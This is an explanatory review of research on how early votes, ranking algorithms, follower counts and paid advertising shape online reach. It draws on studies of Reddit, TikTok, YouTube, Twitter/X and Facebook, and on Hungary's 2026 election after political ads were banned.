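Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested a much smaller intervention than the inverted chart, a single vote. *Social influence bias* (2013) describes their experiment on a news-discussion site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments one upvote, gave others one downvote and left the rest alone.

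The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote a comment that had received the free upvote, and its final score was 25% higher on average. It was also 30% more likely to end up with a very high score, according to MIT News. The strength of the effect varied by topic. Downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because some readers added more downvotes while others offset them with upvotes (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

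That site listed comments by time, so the extra votes could not have come from better placement. Reddit is more like a modern feed because it ranks posts partly by votes. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a program on Reddit that picked a new post every two minutes and, after a delay of up to an hour, gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. They checked the scores of 93,019 posts four days later.

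One upvote raised a Reddit post's final score by 11% on average and made the post about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. One downvote lowered the final score by 5% on average. In a separate test on comments, an upvote brought no clear gain, but a downvote lowered scores by 37%. Reddit scores are so unequal that a few hits can sway an average, and the effects on posts were clearest after the researchers left out the top 1%. The downvote results also suggest that a rival may be able to bury content with little effort where votes decide placement, a risk that Muchnik and colleagues did not find.

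### Whether a bigger push helps more

*Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) lists the four sites where Van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil tested the effects of early success: the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. They gave randomly chosen people or projects a donation, a favorable rating, an editing award or some signatures. On Kickstarter, they donated to half of 200 projects that had not yet raised any money. Other people then gave to 70% of the projects they had funded, compared with 39% of the rest.

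Larger gifts did little more than small ones. Twice as much funding did not bring twice as much success, according to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014). Kang, one of the researchers, said that the initial boost is what matters, and that it helps those who start with very little the most. Lab Manager's *Study shows success breeds success* makes the stronger claim that greater initial success did not produce greater success later.

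The petition results were weaker than the others. In 2016, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues acknowledged that the free signatures in the first study had not significantly changed how many people signed afterwards, perhaps because 200 petitions were too few. For *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, they posted 400 nearly identical petitions to the same site and gave them a wider range of starting signatures. Petitions that started with more signatures went on to attract more, but the effect was small.

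These results favor spreading a small budget thinly. On Kickstarter, giving one early donation to each of 100 projects led about 31 more of them to get further support than would have otherwise. Giving all 100 donations to one project could have helped only that project. Someone who posts a lot and has little money might do best to give each post a little help at the start and let viewers decide which ones go further.

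A large budget can still buy a large audience, because an ad puts a message in front of people whether or not it looks popular. It is the unpaid bonus from looking popular that seems to level off. The Music Lab suggests how much prominent placement could be worth. Suppose a weak song holds the top place in a sorted list and 20% of the people who play it download it, while a strong song sits in the middle and 60% of its listeners download it. With about 50% of people playing the top song and 5% playing the middle one, the results are:

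Weak song at the top: 0.50 × 0.20 = 10% of visitors download it

Strong song in the middle: 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of visitors download it

The weak song gets more than three times as many downloads as the strong one, although listeners like the strong one three times as much. An advertiser who buys the top place gets this advantage while they keep paying. After that, it lasts only if the early downloads keep the song near the top.

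The early-push experiments are only partly comparable to social media ads. Researchers gave items votes, signatures or donations, which made them look popular or approved. Buying fake likes is similar, but an ordinary ad also reaches new people who may share the message, as in the seed-audience model of Watts and Peretti. The diminishing returns that van de Rijt and colleagues found may not apply to this added reach.

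### Viral ads that persuade less

Reaching an audience also matters less if the message does not persuade. MIT economist Catherine Tucker studied this in *The Reach and Persuasiveness of Viral Video Ads* (2015), using 400 video ads made to spread online and about 24,000 survey responses. Half of the respondents saw one of the ads and half saw an unrelated video. All then answered questions about the advertised product, such as whether they would consider buying it.

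Ads were about 10% less persuasive on average for every additional million views they had received online, except for those that drew many comments as well as many views. Tucker's evidence suggests that these exceptions had spread because they were funny or visually appealing, while the less persuasive ads had relied on outrage.

An ad with more views could still persuade more people. If an ad with 1 million views works at 90% of full strength and one with 2 million works at 80%, the second persuades far more people. Tucker also randomized only who saw each ad in the survey, not how many views the ads had, so something else about the popular ads, such as the kind of product, could account for part of the pattern. Even so, view counts probably overstate influence most for posts that spread by provoking people.

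### What Twitter's ranking selected

Ranking by engagement could reward content people value, or content they react to but wish they had not seen. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, and left out ads. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

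The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings varied among the newest tweets.

| Participants' rating | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship, political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side, political tweets | +0.24 |
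| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet picked by the algorithm would be angrier than one of the newest political tweets about 70% of the time. For tweets of all kinds, users would prefer the algorithm's choice to one of the newest tweets only about 52% of the time. Users liked the algorithm's political choices less than the newest political tweets. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

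Engagement on Twitter was therefore a poor guide even to what users said they wanted, let alone to merit more broadly. This matters for people without a budget because they can write an angry post without spending much money. Tucker's results suggest that such a post may be less persuasive than its reach implies.

Milli and colleagues then sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisanship, but largely by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Asking people what they value, as YouTube does in its surveys, would thus fix only part of the problem.

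The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only two weeks, which were also unusual. The news site *Platformer* reported on 14 February 2023 that Twitter's engineers had just multiplied the ranking scores of Elon Musk's tweets by 1,000. Musk called the report bogus. If it was accurate, part of what the researchers recorded reflected the owner's choice rather than predicted engagement.

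### A seven-week experiment on X

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. According to Nature Asia's summary, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), people with the algorithmic feed engaged more with X, moved towards more conservative policy priorities and became more likely to follow conservative activists.

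Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not have the opposite effect. People who made this switch kept much the same views and went on following the same kinds of accounts. A recommender can therefore have a lasting effect, because people keep following the accounts it introduced them to after they stop using it. A short period of recommendation could likewise give an unknown author an audience that remains after the recommendations end.

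The algorithm also showed more posts from conservatives and political activists, and fewer from traditional news outlets. News outlets have staff, well-known names and millions of followers, so this is some evidence that established accounts don't always win. It is weaker evidence that unfunded accounts win, because activists can have wealthy backers and the researchers did not sort accounts by budget.

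The effects on opinion were limited too, with no significant change in which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The experiment covered one country and one platform, and X has since replaced the algorithm. Earlier experiments with Meta found little change in political attitudes when people switched to a chronological feed. This agrees with half of the result on X, since Meta's users had already spent years with the algorithm when those experiments began.

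### From a list of songs to a personalized feed

The Music Lab was far smaller and simpler than any social media feed. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it and people can sample only a tiny fraction of what is on offer. The third experiment supports the point about sampling. If playing seven of the 48 songs instead of three or four made quality count for more, quality should count for less when a viewer sees a few hundred posts out of many millions.

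A recommender changes how that sampling works. Music Lab participants chose songs from a menu while looking at download counts. On TikTok, the software selects each video and starts playing it before the viewer has chosen anything, so viewers have less opportunity to follow the crowd. Ranking videos by likes per impression would remove much of the herding that Krumme and colleagues found, but a video's reach would still depend partly on who happened to be among its first few hundred viewers.

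Every member of a Music Lab group also saw the same counts. A personalized feed could have detected that older listeners enjoyed "Life's Mystery" and played it to them, whatever the teenagers thought. Posts that appeal strongly to a minority probably depend less on luck in such a feed than on a single public chart. But success with one audience may be a poor predictor of how a post will do with everyone else, as the comparison between Experiments 2 and 3 suggests.

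The largest difference is that none of the songs in the first two experiments had any advertising. They also started with no downloads and no fans, so the researchers could compare quality with luck, but the results cannot show how either compares with an ad budget. To test that, a researcher could randomly assign new posts from unknown accounts to get $10 of ads, $1,000 of ads or none, then count the unpaid views each post receives after the ads stop.

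## Measurements of who gets seen

Much of the evidence about real feeds comes from public view counts. They cover millions of posts, including those that almost nobody saw, but they don't easily separate a post's appeal from its author's existing audience, its timing or the platform's choices.

### Followers and reach on TikTok

In June 2020, TikTok users urged one another to register for tickets to a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then stay away. For *#TulsaFlop*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2020) collected 619 videos making this appeal, from 616 users. They also collected as many as 500 recent videos by each user, for a total of 80,682.

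One of the rally videos got over 2 million plays, though its author had fewer than 20,000 followers and no other video with more than 100,000 plays. An account with a small following could reach a mass audience, but few did. Although 76% of users got more plays for their rally video than for their median video, the typical gain was only 90 plays. A handful of hits raised the average gain to 9,606.

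Bandy and Diakopoulos then used rank correlation to measure how closely play counts followed other figures across the whole collection. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the videos in exactly the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Compared with a video's plays | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Likes | 0.86 |
| Comments | 0.58 |
| Shares | 0.52 |
| Author's followers | 0.48 |

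Accounts with more followers tended to get more plays, but there were many exceptions. The figure of 0.48 may be too high an estimate of followers' influence, because the researchers counted followers after the videos had come out. A popular video attracts followers, so some accounts were large because of their plays. The users were also not typical of TikTok, since all had joined the same protest.

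Guinaudeau, Munger and Votta compared political videos on TikTok and YouTube in *Fifteen Seconds of Fame* (2022), using nearly 2 million videos from 11,546 TikTok accounts. They found that views depended more on individual videos going viral on TikTok than on YouTube. This matches TikTok's claim that its recommender does not use follower counts directly.

A new follower is worth much less to a creator on TikTok than in a feed built from people's subscriptions, because most TikTok views are of accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, paid 347 users for copies of their TikTok histories, which held 9.2 million video views up to February 2022. Only 10.3% of those views were of accounts the person already followed. Over participants' first 120 days of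 use, the average number of accounts they followed rose from 40 to 350, but the share of views from followed accounts stayed at about 10%.

However, Zannettou and colleagues found that the videos people saw from accounts they didn't follow were significantly more popular across TikTok than those from accounts they did follow. Many of the views from non-followers may therefore have gone to established creators rather than unknown ones.

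Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used the same records to estimate how often TikTok tries something new. They counted a recommendation as personalized if it matched a person's earlier behavior, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the person had liked. Between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos were personalized by this measure. The rest may have been experiments with new subjects, which would give creators outside a viewer's known interests many chances to appear. But TikTok can explore a new subject by showing that subject's most popular creator, and it may have personalized some of these videos in ways that hashtags don't reveal.

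The newest data come from Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*. They tracked 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour from 3 to 28 April 2026. The accounts had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers. Among videos about Trump, plays rose with followers roughly as follows:

plays ∝ followers^0.73

By this rule, an account with ten times as many followers gets about 5.4 times as many plays, so plays per follower fall by almost half. Among videos about Israel and Palestine, the exponent was close to zero, so larger accounts had almost no advantage.

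The two results differ too much for either to serve as a general rule for TikTok. Ibrahim and Girmay chose the accounts by hand, and the Israel–Palestine accounts also differed in language and in the age of their videos when tracking began. Even the smallest account had more followers than most new accounts ever get.

A feed that relies little on followers can still concentrate attention. *Political supply on TikTok* (Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues, 2025) calls political TikTok an "attention oligopoly", meaning that a few accounts get much of the viewing.

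### Why likes and plays rise together

It is tempting to read the correlation of 0.86 as proof that likes bring plays. The correlation would be high even if TikTok ignored likes completely, because people have to see a video before they can like it:

likes = plays × like rate

Suppose TikTok gave out plays at random, without regard to how much viewers liked each video. A video with a million plays would still collect more likes than one with a hundred. If plays and like rates are unrelated, the correlation between likes and plays, both measured on a logarithmic scale, is:

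correlation = σₚ / √(σₚ² + σᵣ²)

Here σₚ is the spread of plays and σᵣ is the spread of like rates. Plays vary far more than like rates do. If σₚ is 2 and σᵣ is 1, plays typically differ from the middle value by a factor of about seven and like rates by a factor of about three, and the correlation is 0.89. This is slightly higher than the correlation Bandy and Diakopoulos found, even though likes have no effect on plays in the example.

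The same problem affects their finding that rally videos got no more plays than other videos with similar engagement. They concluded that TikTok had not singled out the protest for promotion. But if TikTok had promoted the videos, the extra viewers would have added likes too, so the promotion could have looked like ordinary popularity.

A better test would check whether TikTok showed videos to more people when a larger share of their first few hundred viewers liked them. Ibrahim and Girmay offer a rougher test, because they measured engagement per view. In their data, a randomly chosen anti-Trump account has higher engagement per view than a randomly chosen pro-Trump account about three times in four. The same comparison favors pro-Palestinian accounts over pro-Israel accounts about four times in five. Yet neither side had a clear advantage in plays per follower.

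This is some evidence against a simple link from engagement to reach, but not strong evidence, because the study had too few accounts to rule out small or moderate differences in reach. The median pro-Palestinian account was also 3.6 times as large, and large accounts can get fewer plays per follower for reasons unrelated to their content.

Ibrahim and Girmay mainly warn that repeated measurements of the same videos can make it look as if a platform is secretly hiding someone's posts. Their hourly tracking produced 173,050 records of videos on the three topics they studied, but successive records of one video are nearly identical, so the data held only as much information as about 960 separate videos. When the researchers assigned accounts to political sides at random, a test that treated every record as independent still found a "significant" difference in reach 95% of the time. A comparison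 that gave each account one value found no difference in reach between the real sides. Marketers can make the same mistake if they treat daily dashboard readings as independent evidence of throttling.

### The typical video

Few videos get many views. Researchers need a random sample to find out what usually happens to a video, but the platforms don't supply one. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) made one for YouTube by generating random video addresses and checking which ones worked.

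In a random sample of about 10,000 YouTube videos, the median video had 39 views, according to *How big is YouTube?*, a post by Ethan Zuckerman, one of the researchers. Zuckerman adds that YouTube prefers to recommend videos with at least 10,000 views. In the sample, 13% of videos had more than 1,000 views and 4.9% had none, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023). The top 16 videos had more than half of the sample's total views.

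*TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) gives updated figures and reports that a video with 150 views ranks ahead of about two thirds of YouTube videos. It also cites Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, who found that attention was significantly more unequal on X than on YouTube.

TikTok's numbers are similar. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026) describes a way to collect more than 99% of the posts from a chosen period. One hour produced about 5.2 million videos from 3.7 million accounts, and the most common view counts were around 100. In Bandy and Diakopoulos's older and less representative collection, 37% of videos had 100 plays or fewer, and 86% had 1,000 or fewer. The top 1% received 76% of all plays, averaging more than 300 times as many per video as the rest.

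Samples from TikTok's official research service are less reliable. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) found that median views had risen over the years. But Zheng and colleagues point out that more than 55% of the supposedly random videos were posted on Saturdays, so the service was not sampling evenly from all posted videos.

Many of the people counted here never wanted a mass audience. The YouTube sample includes homework assignments, recorded Zoom meetings and three-second clips of ceremonies. Someone who works hard to reach strangers should beat the median, perhaps by a lot. Still, the median is a useful check on advice based on hits, and it gives reason to doubt that a new account could reach millions just by posting regularly. How much repeated posting helps depends on whether the account has any real chance of a hit.

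### Predicting a hit in advance

Someone who could predict which posts would succeed would need fewer attempts. In *Everyone's an Influencer* (2011), Eytan Bakshy, Jake Hofman, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested whether such prediction was possible on Twitter. They followed 74 million posts in which 1.6 million users shared links during two months of 2009, and traced who passed each link on to their own followers. Such a chain is called a cascade.

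Most links did not spread. The median cascade contained only the person who posted the link, and the average cascade contained 1.14 people. In Watts and Peretti's seed-audience model, that average means each person who posted a link led about 0.12 others to post it (1 − 1/1.14), far below the level needed for growth.

Users with many followers and a record of successful links were more likely to start large cascades. But most of their links still didn't start one, so average results for a group of users were much easier to predict than the result of any one post. People hired to rate the links gave higher marks for interest and positive feeling to those that spread further, but these ratings didn't usefully improve predictions that already included the user's followers and past success.

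Bakshy and colleagues concluded from this that, under many assumptions about prices, a company would do better to pay many ordinary users, each with a small influence, than to pay famous ones. Famous users charge a lot, and nobody can tell which of their posts will spread.

In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016), Goel, Anderson, Hofman and Watts examined about a billion cases of sharing on Twitter. They found that a link's popularity depended mainly on the size of its largest single broadcast, meaning the number of people who got the link directly from the same user. Some links spread through long chains from friend to friend, but this was not the usual way to reach a big audience. An unknown author on Twitter in those years therefore usually needed a well-followed account to share the post.

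In the later study by Martin and colleagues, the author's record was again the best single predictor of a tweet's success. New accounts have no such record, so their posts, which matter most to this question, are the hardest to predict.

Newer models can analyze content in more detail than these studies did because they can process both the images and the sound in a video. In *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues trained two models on Snapchat videos to predict how well each video would hold viewers' attention. The model that processed audio did better than the one that didn't, and a combination of the two won a 2025 competition on this task.

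A tool like this could help a creator choose the best of twenty drafts. But it predicts how people will respond to a video once they see it, not how many will see it. Two videos that hold attention equally well can still get audiences of very different sizes if one does badly with its first few hundred viewers. Better models may therefore reduce the number of dull posts without removing much of the luck in how many people see each one.

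### The decline of page reach on Facebook

Digiday's *Why organic reach on Facebook is not dead yet* reported in 2014 that brands' organic reach on Facebook, the share of followers they reached without paying, had fallen from about 16% in April 2012 to the low single digits.

Brands still reached 25% of their followers each month from January to September 2014, according to the analytics firm Socialbakers, so the fall was less complete than it sounds. Monthly reach can be much higher than the reach of one post because different posts reach different people. If each post reaches a random 3% of followers, ten posts reach about 26% of them at least once. Celebrities reached 54% of their followers in a month and media companies 58%, so Facebook's changes did not affect every kind of page equally.

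The advertising agency Deep Focus found that the minimum reach a brand could expect from a post fell from 5.5% of followers in 2013 to 1.5% in 2014. For a page with 100,000 followers, that was a drop from 5,500 people to 1,500. But each additional like, comment or share was associated with a larger increase in reach than before.

A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose each percentage point of engagement added 2 points of reach in 2013 and 4 points in 2014. (These two numbers are invented, but the minimums are Deep Focus's.)

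| Share of viewers who engage | Reach in 2013 | Reach in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 3% | 11.5% | 13.5% |

A dull post loses almost half its reach in this example, while a very engaging one gains. If most company posts are dull, their average reach falls.

Deep Focus made content for brands, so it benefited if clients believed they needed better content. Its result also has the same weakness as the TikTok correlations, because a post that reaches more people has more chances to collect likes. Still, the result fits Facebook's statements at the time that it was protecting users from bad brand posts and that brands had diluted people's attention by posting so often.

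The volume of posts alone would have cut reach considerably. Facebook told advertisers in June 2014 that about 1,500 posts could appear in an average user's feed at each visit, and that it showed about 300 of them. Even a neutral feed would have left four in five unseen. Critics suspected that Facebook had cut brands' reach to sell ads. The volume of posts does not rule that out, because Facebook still chose which 300 to show and could sell advertising to companies whose posts were left out.

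Digiday reported that the best results came from posts that did well on their own and then received an advertising budget. According to Deep Focus, posts with little engagement struggled to reach many people however much the brand spent. That claim is too strong, because a company can raise its bid in the ad auction.

TikTok may be going through a similar change. Net Influencer's *TikTok content volume up nearly 80 percent in early 2026* describes data from Metricool, which sells social media management tools. Metricool's customers posted almost 80% more on TikTok in January and February 2026 than a year earlier, while average views per post fell by 31% to about 32,900. Their total views therefore rose by roughly 24% (1.8 × 0.69 ≈ 1.24), but were spread across many more posts.

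Part of the increase in posts could have come from Metricool gaining customers. The average of 32,900 views is hundreds of times what an ordinary TikTok video gets, partly because Metricool's customers include accounts with over a million followers, and partly because a few hits can raise an average greatly.

### The most widely seen posts on Facebook

Meta's quarterly reports on widely viewed content list the posts that reached the most people in the United States, excluding ads. In the second quarter of 2021, about 80 million people saw the top post, a word puzzle from Gaur Gopal Das, an Indian motivational speaker. He told readers that the first words they spotted would describe their reality. Other posts near the top included a question about whether sugar belongs in spaghetti and an invitation for people over 30 who looked young to share a photo.

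These posts cost almost nothing to make. They asked questions that anyone could answer in a few words, which drew comments, and comments helped posts spread. They are good evidence that cheap posts can reach tens of millions of people without advertising, but poor evidence that Facebook rewarded merit. A campaign also could not easily fit a political argument into a word puzzle.

Facebook's earlier report, covering the first quarter of 2021, shows a larger gap between engagement and merit. The company did not publish it until August, after the *New York Times* revealed that it had been held back. The most viewed link, with nearly 54 million views, was a news story about a Florida doctor who had died after a COVID-19 vaccination. The medical examiner later could not establish that the vaccine had caused the death, but many people who saw only the headline may have concluded that it had.

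The most-viewed posts now reach fewer accounts. The top post in the second quarter of 2026 reached 38.9 million, about half as many as the word puzzle five years earlier. More personalized feeds may be dividing attention among more posts, but the number also depends on the topic of that quarter's top post and on changes in Meta's methods. Even the top twenty posts together make up a tiny share of feed views, so someone who wanted to influence a large part of the public would need many moderately successful posts or a single extremely unusual one.

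The lists also don't show whether a page owner had earlier bought ads to attract followers.

### Elon Musk's effect on Twitter

Reach can also depend on who runs the platform. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues reanalyzed the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023. To balance the mostly Democratic sample, they matched 188 left-leaning people with 188 right-leaning ones. They counted how many of the 376 saw each account in the algorithmic feed and how many in the chronological one.

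Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 people and the algorithmic feeds of 179. The next most visible account, President Biden's official one, fell from 74 to 68. Large news organizations fell much further, the Associated Press from 52 people to 12 and the *New York Times* from 56 to 23. Several right-wing commentators gained, including Jack Posobiec, who went from 31 to 63.

Efstratiou and colleagues next examined which traits went with a gain, using 2,667 accounts. Follower count had no clear effect. Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted since buying Twitter gained nearly one standard deviation more than others. This was an extra 1.5 people out of 376, or about four in every thousand. Accounts that posted more tweets likely to stir up conflict also gained, while official business and government accounts lost, as did accounts that often posted links.

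A paid badge made no clear difference, but Buffer later found a large gap between subscribers and other accounts. Both results can be right, because Buffer compared total impressions two years later and did not look at how much the algorithm changed them.

Right-leaning accounts had no significant advantage once the researchers controlled for Musk's attention, the accounts' posting style and the other traits. Musk had interacted with 99 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance, and they also posted more tweets that stirred up conflict. Left-leaning accounts still lost some visibility after these adjustments.

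Musk's replies may have caused some of the gains. Twitter's recommender often found strangers' posts through the activity of people a viewer followed, and more participants followed Musk than anyone else. A reply from Musk could therefore have introduced an account to a very large network. But Musk may also have noticed and answered accounts that were already becoming popular for other reasons, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Together, the traits explained only about a quarter of the variation in gains.

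The study measured what the algorithm added to or took from an account's existing audience, so the result on followers does not mean that they were useless. An account that appeared in 50 people's chronological feeds and 50 people's algorithmic feeds would show no gain, yet it would still reach far more people than an account that nobody followed.

It also left out unknown accounts. To enter the analysis, an account needed at least three followers among the 376 participants, or nearly 1% of a group recruited without regard to whom they followed, and very few accounts are that well known. The findings therefore describe only competition among accounts that already had an audience, in which a provocative commentator with the owner's attention could overtake a news agency.

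## Elections in which advertising was banned or outspent

View counts are rarely published alongside what the author paid for promotion. For elections, some of this spending is public because Meta and Google have published archives showing who bought political ads and for how much. The most useful case is Hungary, where the governing party lost most of its online advertising six months before an election. Two US campaigns that drew huge online audiences allow a rougher comparison of organic reach and spending.

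### The end of political ads in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising took effect on 10 October 2025. Platforms that sell political ads must label them and disclose who paid. They may not target ads using sensitive data such as political opinions, and they need explicit consent to collect people's data for political advertising (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). Meta objected that the rules would leave it with a product that "doesn't work for advertisers or users". Google stopped selling political ads in the EU in late September and Meta stopped on 6 October, although the law did not require them to.

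The change mattered more in Hungary than almost anywhere else. In the three months to the end of September, advertisers there spent about €5.5 million on political ads on Meta's platforms. That was almost as much as in Germany, which has eight times the population, according to Lakmusz's *Fidesz spent crazy amounts of money on Facebook-ads* (2025).

Most of the money came from Fidesz, the right-wing party of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, and its allies in the media and in organizations that campaigned on its behalf. Fidesz had governed since 2010. The table shows ad spending on Meta and Google from 29 December 2024 to 27 September 2025, using figures from *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025* by Political Capital, a Budapest think tank.

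| Advertisers | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz and its politicians | €3.4 million | 32% |
| Pro-government organizations | €3.1 million | 29% |
| Pro-government media | €1.9 million | 18% |
| Government institutions | €0.8 million | 8% |
| All other parties and their politicians | €0.8 million | 8% |
| Everyone else | €0.6 million | 5% |

The first four groups together spent €9.2 million, which was 87% of the total and 11 times as much as all other parties combined. At the average price parties paid Meta in the 2024 European elections, that sum would have bought about 2.8 billion impressions, or roughly one a day for every person in Hungary.

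Between July and September 2025, €1.08 million went on ads for Orbán's page, while Fidesz's main challenger, Péter Magyar's Tisza party, spent €29,000 on Meta's platforms, according to Lakmusz. Tisza spent 77 million forints (about €190,000) on Facebook and YouTube ads from its founding to August 2025, according to Telex's *What will Fidesz do when one of its most powerful campaign weapons* (2025). Reports that Magyar had never spent anything on political ads are therefore misleading unless they refer to Magyar alone, not the party.

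On 12 April 2026, Tisza won two thirds of the seats in parliament on a record turnout of more than 77%.

### Magyar's lead before the ban

Magyar was ahead of Orbán on Facebook long before the ads stopped, so the ban does not explain how he first took the lead.

In 2021, before Magyar entered politics, Orbán drew 12.28 million likes, comments and shares, the most of any Hungarian politician, according to Hungary Today. Magyar, a former government insider once married to Orbán's justice minister, became famous in February 2024 by criticizing the government on Facebook during a scandal over a presidential pardon. His interview on the YouTube channel Partizán soon drew more than two million views, in a country of fewer than ten million people.

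By the European Parliament election in June 2024, Magyar's posts were getting more interactions than Orbán's, although Magyar had bought no Facebook ads, according to a study of the party leaders' Facebook campaigns (Burai, Bagi and Juhász, 2026, *A magyar politikai vezetők 2024-es európai parlamenti Facebook-kampányának összehasonlító elemzése*). A social media specialist at the news site Telex said that Magyar had the highest organic reach every month (cited in Bodi and Weiler, 2025, *My Europe*). Outsiders usually cannot see how many people a post reached, so that claim may also be based on interactions.

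Magyar's lead therefore began at least 16 months before Meta's ban. It is also more impressive than it looks, because when a page pays to promote a post, reactions from people who see the ad generally count towards the post's total. Orbán's figures before the ban would have included many such reactions, and Magyar's still exceeded them.

The lead was large after the ban. Komuves (2026) reports Telex's count for February 2026 in *Hungary's PM Orban mobilises online backers for election challenge*. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

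| Facebook, February 2026 | Magyar | Orbán |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 833,000 | 1.5 million |
| Posts | 179 | 278 |
| Reactions | 9.6 million | 5.2 million |
| Reactions per post | about 53,600 | about 18,700 |
| Reactions per follower | 11.5 | 3.5 |

Magyar got almost three times as many reactions per post with little more than half the followers. By this measure, the large following that Fidesz had spent years and a lot of money building was worth less than his smaller, more enthusiastic one.

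These counts cannot show how much the ban widened the gap, because they do not compare the months just before it with the months just after. The response to each post on Orbán's page seems to have held up fairly well, averaging 17,400 likes in 2021 and 18,700 reactions in February 2026. But he posted almost five times as often, with 278 posts in February 2026 against no more than about 60 a month implied by the 2021 figures.

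*Túlfeszített húr* (2026), an account of the campaign by the Hungarian media monitor Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely, describes the same strategy. Orbán and the best-known pro-government influencers posted so much content on social media that their reach did not fall drastically.

The two parties' totals changed later than their leaders' did. Telex regularly adds up likes for the 15 most-liked Hungarian politicians on Facebook. In early 2026, six Tisza politicians on the list had 14.4 million likes and four Fidesz politicians had 8.7 million, according to Telex's *Polish analysis finds that Orbán has lost the digital battle against Magyar*. This was the first time in 130 counts that Fidesz politicians did not have the most likes.

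Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) likewise found that Tisza candidates' posts drew twice as many reactions as those of Fidesz politicians, even though the Tisza candidates had fewer followers. The ban may have contributed to this lead, but Tisza was a new party and most of its candidates became known only as the election approached, so they would probably have gained ground anyway.

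### What Fidesz lost with its ads

A single talk show offers better evidence of the ads' effect. In 2025, Fidesz launched *Harcosok órája* ("The Hour of Fighters"), a morning program hosted by Balázs Németh, a party spokesman. Telex reported that its episodes drew 20,000 to 30,000 viewers organically and hundreds of thousands with Facebook ads. In August, Telex wrote that the audience might fall to a tenth once the ads ended. Mérték Médiaelemző Műhely reports that the audience did collapse, and that the ban also hurt the reach of Alexandra Szentkirályi, another Fidesz politician.

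This comparison follows the same program before and after it lost its ads, so it avoids many of the differences between Magyar and Orbán. It suggests that paid views made up most of the audience and that the ads built little lasting viewership. If many of the people who saw the ads had shared or followed the program, its organic audience should have grown enough to limit the decline. A new show may also lose viewers as its novelty wears off, but that would rarely cause such a sudden drop.

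Fidesz tried to replace the ads with volunteers. Its Fight Club, a private Facebook group of about 60,000 supporters, was told to like, share and comment on chosen posts. Local "digital civic circles" did similar work. In March 2026, Orbán asked supporters to spend at least ten minutes a day on this for 40 days.

The results disappointed the party. Political Capital found that both networks had only a limited effect on reach, and that ads had reached a much broader audience across many pages at once. Csaba Molnár, a researcher at the think tank, had already given Telex a likely reason. When activists engage with a post, Facebook tends to show it to people with similar interests, who mostly support the party already. An advertiser can choose an audience that would otherwise never have come across the post.

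Political Capital reports that journalists at Telex found about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles that liked Fidesz politicians' posts. Fidesz's totals therefore overstate how many real people responded, and the true gap between the parties may have been wider than the published one.

The ban also failed to stop some political ads on Meta's platforms, mainly from pro-government advertisers. Meta removed many of them, but often only after they had reached many people. Arning, in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, estimates that one pro-government group spent at least €200,000 on such ads after the ban. The same group had spent €941,000 in the three months before October, so the ban seems to have cut its spending sharply. Arning could not make a similar estimate for YouTube because Google's archive lists no breaches.

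### Who gained from the ban

Observers disagree about which side the ban helped. According to UTS, journalists at Lakmusz argue that it had a good effect overall because it disrupted Fidesz's propaganda. The CHESNO Movement, a Ukrainian election watchdog, argues in *Peace, Zelensky, Druzhba* that it deepened the inequality between the parties. By various estimates, Fidesz and its allies controlled about 80% of the Hungarian media, and they could use news outlets, bloggers and think tanks to spread messages that the party had previously advertised.

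The spending figures support the first view. The ban removed a tool on which Fidesz's side had outspent all other parties 11 to one and which Tisza had barely used. Fidesz kept its media advantage, but it had that before the ban too. CHESNO is right, though, that the money became harder to trace. When a loyal newspaper posts a party's message on Facebook, the post counts as organic even if public funds keep the newspaper in business.

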